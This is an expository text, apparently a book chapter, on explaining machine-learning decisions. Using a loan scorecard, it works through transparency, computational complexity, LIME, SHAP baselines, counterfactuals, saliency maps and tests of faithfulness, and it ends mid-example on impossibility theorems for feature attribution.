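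A person can see every part of a system and still not know what it does. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) explains how by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data involved.

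Creel writes about scientific computing, but the loan scorecard can fail in the same three places. The lender may publish the rule that debt above 10,000 subtracts 25 points, while its code treats a blank debt field as "above 10,000". Someone who had only the rule would not discover this. Or the rule and the code may both be correct, but on 3 March the system may have fetched the file of another woman with the same name. Only a record of that run would show the error.

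Creel's own examples show that experts miss such problems too. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory, which reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal. Creel also counts biased data as a problem with a particular run of a program. Courts use scores that predict reoffending partly from prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the scores will carry that bias, and people can only notice it if they know how the data were produced.

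A system can have any of the three kinds of transparency without the others. Given the weights and the input, a person could in principle trace, unit by unit, how a small neural network classifies an image. According to Creel, that person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. The network therefore lacks functional transparency. The developers know the algorithm that *trains* the network, but they can infer little from it about the algorithm that the training produced.

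Philosophers of science had discussed related problems with computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A lender's secret scorecard is opaque to an applicant, but not essentially so, because the lender could publish it. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because nobody can examine and justify every step.

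Even if that carries over to large neural networks, an explanation may still help, because a lot depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys says that a step in a mathematical proof may matter to one reader and be trivial to another. Similarly, an applicant does not need to know every multiplication the model performs. If two facts decided her case and she knows them both, the decision is hardly opaque to her. An auditor who has to certify that the model treats no applicant unlawfully needs to know far more about it, so essential opacity is a much more serious problem for the auditor.

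Creel also objects to Humphreys' emphasis on speed. Even simple calculations run too fast for people to follow live, but people can look at the code and logs afterwards. Someone who spent a lifetime stepping through a large program might still not understand how the steps work together. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making the same point. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

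### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

A rule can also baffle people even when it is short, public and easy to apply. Selbst and Barocas call such rules *nonintuitive*. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they most often eat for breakfast. For example, people who eat bananas might see boots, and people who eat grapes might see sandals. Anyone could learn this rule and predict every advertisement correctly, but nobody could say why the fruit and the shoes are connected.

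Selbst and Barocas prefer "nonintuitive" to "counterintuitive" because people have no expectations about fruit and shoes for the rule to contradict. The old points for length of residence seem to have both problems. Selbst and Barocas cite them as an example of complexity, but on their own they form a short list that anyone can look up, and it is still puzzling that someone who moved in last month should outscore someone who has been there for two years.

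This matters because even when people know what a rule is, they rely on intuition to judge whether it is justified. A doctor can object when the pneumonia model assigns a low risk to patients with asthma, because that clashes with medical knowledge, but nobody has comparable knowledge about bananas and boots. Selbst and Barocas argue that people can use intuition to recognize rules that are obviously good or obviously bad, but that it helps little with rules that are merely strange. Much of machine learning's value comes from finding patterns that people would never have thought of.

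Some critics would solve the problem by requiring models to use causes instead of correlations. Selbst and Barocas reply that causes can be just as strange. A person's behavior may depend on mood, sleep, food and many other things, and careful experiments find causes nobody expected. They seem right that causes can defy intuition, but their reply understates how useful it is to know them. If the lender could tell the applicant that moving house *causes* people to default, she would at least know that staying put would make her a better risk, even if the mechanism seemed odd.

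More disclosure about the model cannot help here, because the whole rule is already public. A lender could use only features with an obvious connection to repayment, but it would then lose any real patterns without one. Selbst and Barocas instead recommend that developers document which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them and what constraints they worked under. These records can show that the developers took care, and they explain how the developers chose the rule. They don't explain why people who eat bananas buy boots, because answering that would require studying the people instead of the model.

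### How hard is it to compute an explanation?

Suppose a computer scientist has the complete model and a fast computer, and wants only a short explanation of one decision. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to compute such explanations for different types of model, assuming that all features and outputs are yes-or-no.

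The *minimum change* is the smallest number of features one must flip to change the output. A *sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's features that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if every feature in it is needed, and *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

The scorecard shows why the last two differ. A man who earns 28,000, owes 12,000 and paid late once scores 50 − 25 − 20 = 5, below the 50 he needs.

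- His debt is a sufficient reason by itself, because nobody with debt above 10,000 gets a loan. It is the minimum sufficient reason.
- His low income and his late payment together are also a sufficient reason, since people with both can score at most 30. This reason is minimal, because someone with only one of the two can still reach 50. But it isn't the minimum, because it has two features.
- The minimum change is two features. He has to reduce his debt and also either earn more or have no late payment.

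So his debt fully guarantees the refusal, but paying it down would not get him the loan.

Barceló and colleagues obtained the following results. The last row concerns a case in which some features are unknown.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum change? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
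| What is the minimum sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the unknown features lead to a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

*Polynomial time* means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the worst case, the work may double with every added feature. For a *coNP-complete* problem, one counterexample is enough to refute a proposed reason, but confirming that none exists may take an exhaustive search. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are harder still, under standard assumptions. To find a network's minimum sufficient reason, a program has to search through many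 sets of features, and confirming even one of them is hard. *#P-complete* problems are hard counting problems.

Linear models are easier to explain because a single ranking of the features gives both the minimum change and the minimum sufficient reason. The program sorts the features by how strongly each pushes towards the current output. The top features are the best ones to flip to change the output, and the best ones to hold fixed to guarantee it.

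The minimum change is also easy to find for a tree. The program starts at the ends of the branches and works back to the root, noting at each question the fewest features that would have to change to reach the opposite result. The minimum sufficient reason is harder to find because it has to rule out every branch that ends in the opposite result. Each feature rules out some of these branches, and finding the fewest features that rule out all of them is a covering problem with no known fast algorithm. A reason that is only minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it, is much easier to find. The program can start with all the features and go through them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still suffice.

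These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, but they do not rank trees against linear models. A minimum sufficient reason is easier to find for linear models, while counting is easier for trees. Exact counting is as hard for linear models as for networks, though a program can efficiently approximate the count for linear models. Depth also seems to matter. The problems are already hard for networks with only a few layers, but a finer analysis of a restricted type of network showed that, under an unproven assumption, the minimum change is strictly easier to find with 6 layers than with 36.

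These results are about the worst case. They show that some networks are hard to explain, but a particular lender's network may not be one of them. A computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 features, but 300 features have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, which is too many to try. An applicant may also be happy with a change slightly larger than the minimum, and a program may find one quickly.

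An explanation that a computer can find easily may be useless to a person. In a linear model with 300 features, the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a decision (a minimum sufficient reason) might contain 150 of them. A program could find this set almost instantly, but it would not help an applicant understand the decision. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that their comparison of models depends on which questions one asks.

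Other researchers have extended the approach. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, apply it to explanations of whole models as well as single decisions, again for trees, linear models and neural networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) covers explanations restricted to the distribution of the data. The restriction is sensible because a sufficient reason in the original sense must hold even for impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers models that combine the outputs of many smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up a separate contribution from each feature.

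Research can only partly remove this obstacle. Researchers can develop methods that work quickly on the networks people build, or that find good approximations. But if the standard assumptions are right, no fast method can find the exact minimum change for every network.

### When the evidence is somewhere else

Even a simple model can be impossible to explain if nobody has all the necessary information. Suppose a lender buys its scores from a vendor, which calculates them from a credit bureau's files, and the bureau gets its entries from banks and shops. When an applicant is refused, the lender has to write the letter explaining why, but it has only her score and perhaps a short list of reasons that came with it. The vendor knows the weights but not whether her file is right. The bureau knows which shop reported a late payment, but not how many points she lost for it. Only the shop can find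 out whether the payment was hers.

Credit decisions were hard to explain long before machine learning. When General Motors' finance company refused Terry Fischl credit, its letter gave him no reason to check his credit report, which contained the errors. Explanations are even harder to get when more companies are involved. If a lender uses a vendor's software, the applicant has no contract with the vendor that would entitle her to an answer. If the vendor builds that software on another company's language model, the vendor itself may not know much about the model.

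Decisions also become harder to explain as time passes. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant in March, the vendor retrains its model in April, and she complains in June. If the lender runs her file through the June model, the explanation it gets will not be of the March decision. To explain that decision, it needs the March version of the model, her data as they stood in March, and the settings of the surrounding software at the time. The reasons behind a rule can also be lost. For example, the one developer who knew why the debt threshold was 10,000 may have left without writing it down.

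In Creel's terms, the lender has lost run transparency. People can examine a finished run only if someone kept the logs. For a system that takes a long sequence of actions, they need a record of every step. Neither education nor research can restore a record that nobody made. Companies can prevent the problem by contract, requiring vendors to keep every version of a model, supply the reasons along with each score, and let outsiders test the system. They have to agree on these terms before the system makes its first decision.

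## How is an explanation of a single decision produced?

A lender that has kept both the model and the applicant's file can explain a decision even if nobody can understand how the model works. The lender changes some facts in copies of the file, runs the model on the copies and compares the scores. The three best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, all work this way, but they explain different things about a decision.

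The loan scorecard doesn't need any of them, so it is useful for checking their results by hand. The examples below also use a *combination model*. Like the scorecard, it starts at 50, adds 20 for income above 30,000 and approves at 50 or more. The scorecard subtracts 25 points for debt above 10,000 and 20 for a late payment. The combination model subtracts only 10 for either one alone, but still subtracts 45 for both together. Our applicant has a high income and both problems, so she gets 50 + 20 − 45 = 25, the same score as before, and the lender refuses her again.

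### LIME: a simple model of nearby cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME fits a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the opaque one, but only for cases similar to the one it has to explain. It has five steps:

1. Describe the case in terms that people can read, such as which words a text contains or which patches an image shows.
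2. Make many copies of the case and switch off randomly chosen items in each.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

As a formula, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

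Here f is the opaque model, z is a copy, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues used to cap the number of features. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The user chooses the width σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

Suppose we divide a copy's weight by four for each changed fact. With only three yes-or-no facts, we can use all eight possible files instead of a random sample. The best surrogate for the combination model then gives +20 for income, −30 for debt and −30 for the late payment. The table shows the four files with a high income.

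| File | Weight | Combination model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and late payment (the applicant) | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Late payment only | 1/4 | 60 | 56 |
| Debt only | 1/4 | 60 | 56 |
| Neither | 1/16 | 70 | 86 |

The surrogate is nearly right for the applicant and quite wrong for people with neither problem, which is acceptable because it only has to work for cases close to hers. Its coefficients depend on the width. Debt and the late payment would each get −22.5 if all the files counted equally, and nearly −35 if the distant files counted for almost nothing. For the scorecard, LIME returns the true points at any width because the scorecard is linear.

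LIME therefore shows which features matter for cases like this one. With many features, a program can try only a sample of the possible copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this random sampling makes the explanation itself uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues name two other limits. If the model's behaviour is far from linear even near the case, there may be no accurate linear surrogate. Some behaviour also can't be explained in terms of the chosen features. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why.

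They also showed what LIME can reveal. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

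### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a *baseline*, the score the explanation starts from.

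Take as the baseline an applicant with a low income, little debt and no late payment, who scores 50. Now replace this person's facts with our applicant's, one at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order of the replacements, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average step over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

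Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the combination model, debt comes before the late payment in half of the orders and subtracts 10 points. In the other half, it comes after the late payment and subtracts 35, because the total penalty rises from 10 to 45. Debt's average contribution is −22.5, and the late payment's is the same by symmetry. In the scorecard, the order makes no difference, so each feature's contribution equals its points.

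| | Scorecard | Combination model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 50 |
| Income | +20 | +20 |
| Debt | −25 | −22.5 |
| Late payment | −20 | −22.5 |
| Applicant's score | 25: refused | 25: refused |
| Score if she owed 10,000 or less | 50: approved | 60: approved |
| Score if she had no late payment | 45: refused | 60: approved |

Under the scorecard, reducing her debt is the only single change that would get the applicant the loan, while under the combination model either change would. If she saw the two sets of attributions, she would probably miss this difference and think that the models treated her in almost the same way. She might even add 22.5 points to her score of 25 under the combination model, get 47.5, and conclude that neither change is enough, though either would bring her to 60. The Shapley value averages the 35 points she would gain from either change with the 10 points that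 the same change would gain someone without the other problem.

Attributions therefore show how the difference between this score and the baseline divides among the features, but not what would happen if one feature changed.

Lundberg and Lee justified the rule with three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the baseline and the attributions add up to the model's output. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the case gets an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if switching to a new model never reduces a feature's contribution, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution doesn't fall. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

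However, this proof takes v as given. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S. The worked example instead used one fixed baseline, a version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley. They argued that the uniqueness proof becomes meaningless because the many definitions of v in use give such different results. That is a bit harsh, because the proof does settle how to divide the difference once somebody has chosen v. But it doesn't help with choosing v, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

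The number of steps needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each added feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead samples altered copies of the applicant and fits a linear model to them, as LIME does, but it weights the copies so that the model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. The linear model must match the scores of both the baseline and the applicant exactly, whereas the LIME surrogate above missed the applicant's score by a point. For models made of decision trees, the later TreeSHAP algorithm uses the trees' structure to compute exact values quickly.

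### Compared with whom?

The choice of baseline can change which feature ranks first. Suppose half of the lender's applicants earn more than 30,000, 60 per cent owe more than 10,000 and 10 per cent paid late in the past year. Their average score on the scorecard is 50 + 10 − 15 − 2 = 43. For a linear model with features varied independently, a feature's attribution is its points times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The table compares our applicant with three baselines. One is her sister, who has the same income and a late payment but owes only 8,000, and who got a loan.

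| Baseline | Score | Income | Debt | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, little debt, no late payment | 50 | +20 | −25 | −20 |
| Her sister | 50 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| Average over all applicants | 43 | +10 | −10 | −18 |

All three rows are correct. But if the lender used the average, it would give the late payment as the main reason in its letter, even though removing the late payment would leave her at 45 and still refused. Debt gets a small share only because most of the other applicants are also in debt.

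SHAP in its usual form uses an average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the result as an answer to "Why this output rather than the average output?" and points out that there may be no possible case with the average output. On this scorecard, for example, nobody can score the average of 43. An average also doesn't help an applicant who narrowly misses approval. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, whose predicted chance of success was 0.73, just below what the bank required. The average was 0.70, so standard SHAP values would explain why she did better than average, but she wants to know why the bank turned her down.

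The obvious remedy is to compare refused applicants with accepted ones, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommended for a rejected loan with a score of 0.28. The bank must still choose which accepted applicants to use. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) considers using the nearest point at which the decision would change as the baseline. This would suit the applicant best, but each applicant would have her own baseline, which a bank might find hard to explain to its customers.

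Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, show how much the choice of comparison group matters in a simulation of credit-bureau data. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of her available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, delinquency was the largest factor. Compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, the largest factor was revolving credit, because those applicants used only 27 per cent of theirs on average. Her file and the model were the same in both comparisons. American credit rules describe comparisons both with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants, so a lender has freedom in choosing the group.

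### Which features may vary separately?

To work out what a feature contributes, a program simulates the feature's absence by replacing its value in the applicant's file. It can draw the replacement independently of the rest of the file or only from values that occur together with the applicant's other facts.

Suppose the lender's files also record whether applicants have a store card, which the scorecard ignores. By chance, everyone with a card owes more than 10,000 and nobody else does. If the program varies the features independently, the card gets zero, because changing it never changes the score. If the program accounts for the correlation, knowing whether an applicant has a card reveals whether she owes more than 10,000. With the average as the baseline, the 10 points for debt then split into 5 for the debt and 5 for the card. The applicant might cancel her card expecting her score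 to change, but it would stay the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each approach is right for some purposes. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by their attributions. Then they replaced as many as ten features with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking produced by varying features independently. This is to be expected, because for a linear model such as theirs, that kind of attribution measures exactly the effect of setting the feature to its average.

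Their other test, which concerned a question about the world, used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. Attributions that accounted for correlations between genes identified more of the 40. A biologist wants to know about every gene that carries information about the response, even if the model used a different gene that carries the same information.

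Varying each feature independently seems the better choice for a refused applicant, who wants to know about the model, but it can produce impossible files. Credit utilisation, for example, is the balance divided by the limit, so a program that changes it alone creates a record that nobody could have. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating utilisation, balance and limit as one block. Varying features in a way that respects their correlations has a technical problem too. If nobody else in the data shares any of the applicant's exact values, any one of those values is enough to identify her file. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out. They suggest smoothing the data, but say it is unclear how much smoothing is right.

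### Counterfactuals: the nearest case with a different result

A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the decision, which the two sets of attributions left out. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give this example: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argued that none of these goals requires explaining the model's internal logic.

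Their method looks for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the original case x and gets the desired output y′:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the output is from the desired one, and d measures how much the case has changed. A small λ lets the search stay close to the original case even if the output is still wrong. As λ grows, a wrong output is penalised more heavily. A program solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The search adjusts the case while the model's weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training, so the same software can do both. The search may stop at a case that is better than its immediate neighbours but isn't the nearest overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start it from several random points, keep the best result, and suggest that the others can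 serve as alternative explanations.

For our applicant, the search is easy. Under the scorecard, the answer is "if you had owed 10,000 or less". Under the combination model, correcting the late payment would also have been enough. A lender that reports only one answer might send her the same sentence under either model, so a single counterfactual can hide a difference between models, just as attributions can. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates counterfactuals that give *sufficient* reasons from those that give *necessary* ones, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a single type of sufficient reason. In the ordinary sense of the words, owing less would be both necessary and sufficient for her under the scorecard, while under the combination model either change is sufficient and neither is necessary.

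### What counts as near, and what is feasible?

To decide which change is smallest, a program has to compare a sum of money with a late payment. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes after dividing each by the feature's *median absolute deviation*, a measure of how much the feature typically varies. Suppose this is 4,000 for debt and 1 for the number of late payments. Reducing the debt by 2,000 then counts as 0.5 and removing the late payment as 1, so under the combination model the nearest counterfactual is about the debt. If debts typically varied by only 1,000, the same reduction would count as 2, and the nearest counterfactual would be about the late payment. (If more than half of borrowers have never paid late, the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula fails, so someone has to pick another scale.)

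Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes to each student's data would have produced an average prediction. These are the answers for one black student under three measures of distance.

| Measure of distance | Earlier grade average | Exam score | Race |
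|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared changes, not scaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, scaled by the standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by the median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Grade averages have a much smaller range than exam scores, so without scaling the program treats even a huge change in grades as small. For one student it suggested an average of −1.6. Explanations produced with the last measure tend to change fewer features, which makes them shorter.

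The table also shows that the network's prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change their race, so someone who saw only those might have thought race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues warn against that inference, because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts that a decision depends on.

The nearest change may also be one that nobody can make. Our applicant can repay 2,000, but she can't undo a late payment, only wait until it is more than a year old. But if the payment was someone else's and was recorded in her file by mistake, she needs a counterfactual that mentions it to contest the decision. A lender that leaves out everything an applicant can't change gives more practical advice, but it may also hide errors in her file.

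*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists further conditions for such advice to be useful. People must be able to make the change in practice, and the change must not affect anything besides this decision. If a man takes a better-paid job because a letter told him to earn more, his length of employment resets to zero, and another lender may count that against him. The model must also stay the same. An applicant who spends six months reducing her debt to 10,000 gains nothing if the lender has meanwhile lowered the limit to 8,000.

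### Images, similar cases and concepts

For images, a list of features would be useless because the features are individual pixels. A *saliency map* instead colours the pixels that affect the output most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. It can miss important pixels when the output has levelled off, because small changes then make no difference. Integrated Gradients therefore moves in small steps from a baseline image, often all black, to the real image. It adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's total by how much the pixel changed. As with Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the real image, and they depend on which baseline is used. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that pixels that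 match the baseline always score zero, so with a black baseline the map can't highlight the fur of a black dog.

An explanation by similar cases shows past cases that resemble the current one, and their outcomes. A program measures the distance between the new case and each stored case, often using the activity of a network's later layers instead of the raw input, and retrieves the closest. People find examples easy to read, and a loan officer may notice a relevant difference between the cases that the model ignores. But someone has to choose the measure of distance, as with counterfactuals. Unless the model itself decides by comparing cases, the examples don't show how it reached the decision.

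Concept-based methods explain decisions in terms people already know, such as "striped" or "debt trouble". To test whether an existing network uses a concept, a researcher collects examples with and without it and finds the direction in the network's activity that best separates them. The researcher then measures how the output changes when the activity moves in that direction. This test covers only the concepts the researcher thought of. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a built-in set of concepts from the input and then calculates the output from them alone, so a person can correct a wrong concept and see the new result. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025), building explanations into a model this way makes them more faithful but can reduce accuracy.

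### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The methods of 2016 and 2017 are still central to the field. Mumuni and Mumuni report that most techniques are applied to a model after training. Sarpong and Commey call feature attribution one of the dominant ways of dealing with complex models. They describe Kernel SHAP as the default method for computing Shapley values for arbitrary models and TreeSHAP as the exact method for trees, though nearly all the papers they surveyed date from 2024 or earlier. In October 2026, Sudjianto and Burakov were still using Shapley values to explain credit refusals, with passing applicants as the baseline. These papers are evidence of what researchers work on, but they provide little evidence of how many lenders or hospitals use each method.

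Much of the newer work concerns how to present the results. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) criticise existing methods for concentrating on a model's outputs and neglecting the data, the training and the quality of the model. They propose a language-model agent that would run several explanation tools and put the results into plain words for each reader. This could help an applicant who can't read a chart of SHAP values, but the agent would still depend on the choices made in calculating those values. If they are calculated by comparing our applicant with the average applicant, the agent's letter will give the late payment as the main reason, however clearly it is written.

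## Do explanations describe what the system actually did?

A refusal letter can be clear and sensible and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode, and the software that writes the letters gives her debt as the reason. She does owe a lot, and lenders often refuse people for that, so she will probably believe it. The explanation is *plausible*, meaning that it makes sense to the people who read it. But it lacks *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. (Some researchers prefer "correctness". Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, use it for computed estimates of how accurately an explanation reflects a model's reasoning.)

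An explanation can also be faithful and look absurd. When Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise wolves using wolf pictures that all contained snow, the faithful explanation for "wolf" was the snow. Asking readers whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure its faithfulness, so researchers have to compare the explanation with the model.

### Testing an explanation against the model

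The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the input. If it ranks debt above the late payment, a researcher can remove each separately from the applicant's file and see which raises the score more. On the loan scorecard, removing the debt adds 25 points and removing the late payment adds 20, so the ranking is right.

Testing an explanation by removing features gets harder when features can stand in for each other. A model might start at 50, add 20 for a high income, and subtract 45 if the applicant has high debt, a late payment or both. Our applicant has a high income and both problems, so she scores 25. Removing either problem leaves her score at 25, so a test that removes one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters, though removing both raises her score to 70. Researchers can remove features in groups, but the number of possible groups doubles with every feature.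 Altered files may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so an odd result may reflect the unusual file more than a bad explanation. The way researchers remove a feature can also favour one explanation method, as it did when Chen and colleagues replaced borrowers' features with average values.

Another test is to replace a model's weights with random numbers and check whether the explanation changes, as it should if it describes the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They illustrate the idea with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient, which serves as the explanation, is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights. For real networks, they randomised all the weights at once, layer after layer, or in a single layer while the rest stayed fixed, and compared the maps before and after. A second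 test compares the map with one from a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels.

Some popular methods failed the randomisation test. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM depended on neither the model's weights nor its training data, though both methods had done very well on other measures. A map that traces an object's edges can look like an explanation even if it has no connection to the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats this warning about edge detectors and uses the same test to check the maps of a new image classifier.

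But failing the test doesn't always mean that a method is unfaithful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of the trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight it. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation and the plain version both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed. Passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful either, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

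A third kind of test plants a known cause, as the two-object pictures did. The researcher creates data in which only certain features determine the answer, trains a model on it, and checks whether the explanation identifies those features. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) did this with synthetic tables and found that no attribution method was best in all conditions. It warns that people who choose a method by reputation may get explanations that are "plausible-sounding but inaccurate".

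The researcher must also make sure that the model uses the planted cause, because a model with two equally good cues may learn the other one. The opposite mistake is common too. In a well-known case, a map for a classifier of cars and horses highlighted a photographer's watermark. Researchers then found that the watermark occurred with only one of the classes, and many people concluded that such maps reveal when a model has learned a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the assumption behind this conclusion, that strongly attributed features are informative for the task, and argues that attributions instead follow how salient a feature is. If so, the map might have highlighted a conspicuous watermark even if it had been equally common in both classes.

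### When methods disagree

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the right explanation in advance. People can compare explanations from several methods, but these often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, and 84 per cent said they had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds that practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust.

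Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. On the scorecard, SHAP can rank either our applicant's late payment or her debt first, depending on the baseline, and both rankings are correct because each baseline gives a different comparison. Attribution charts rarely show which comparison was made, so readers can't tell whether a disagreement comes from an error or from a different comparison.

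*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar explanations of their decisions. A lender using such a model would have fewer conflicting explanations to reconcile. But agreement is weak evidence that the explanations describe what the model actually did, because two methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

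Better methods might have solved these problems, but in 2022 researchers proved that one large family of methods cannot answer a very natural question. Suppose an applicant sees how much her income contributed to her score and wants to know whether earning a little more would raise it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that the attribution may not help her at all. The theorem has three conditions:

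- The method is *complete* and *linear*. Complete is another word for local accuracy: the baseline and the attributions add up to the output. Linear means that if the model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.
- The feature can take a range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood she is asking about.
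- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a simple bent line outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not.

In an invented example, a lender scores applicants with income as the only feature and approves them at 50 points. The baseline is a person who earns 20,000, and our applicant earns 34,000.

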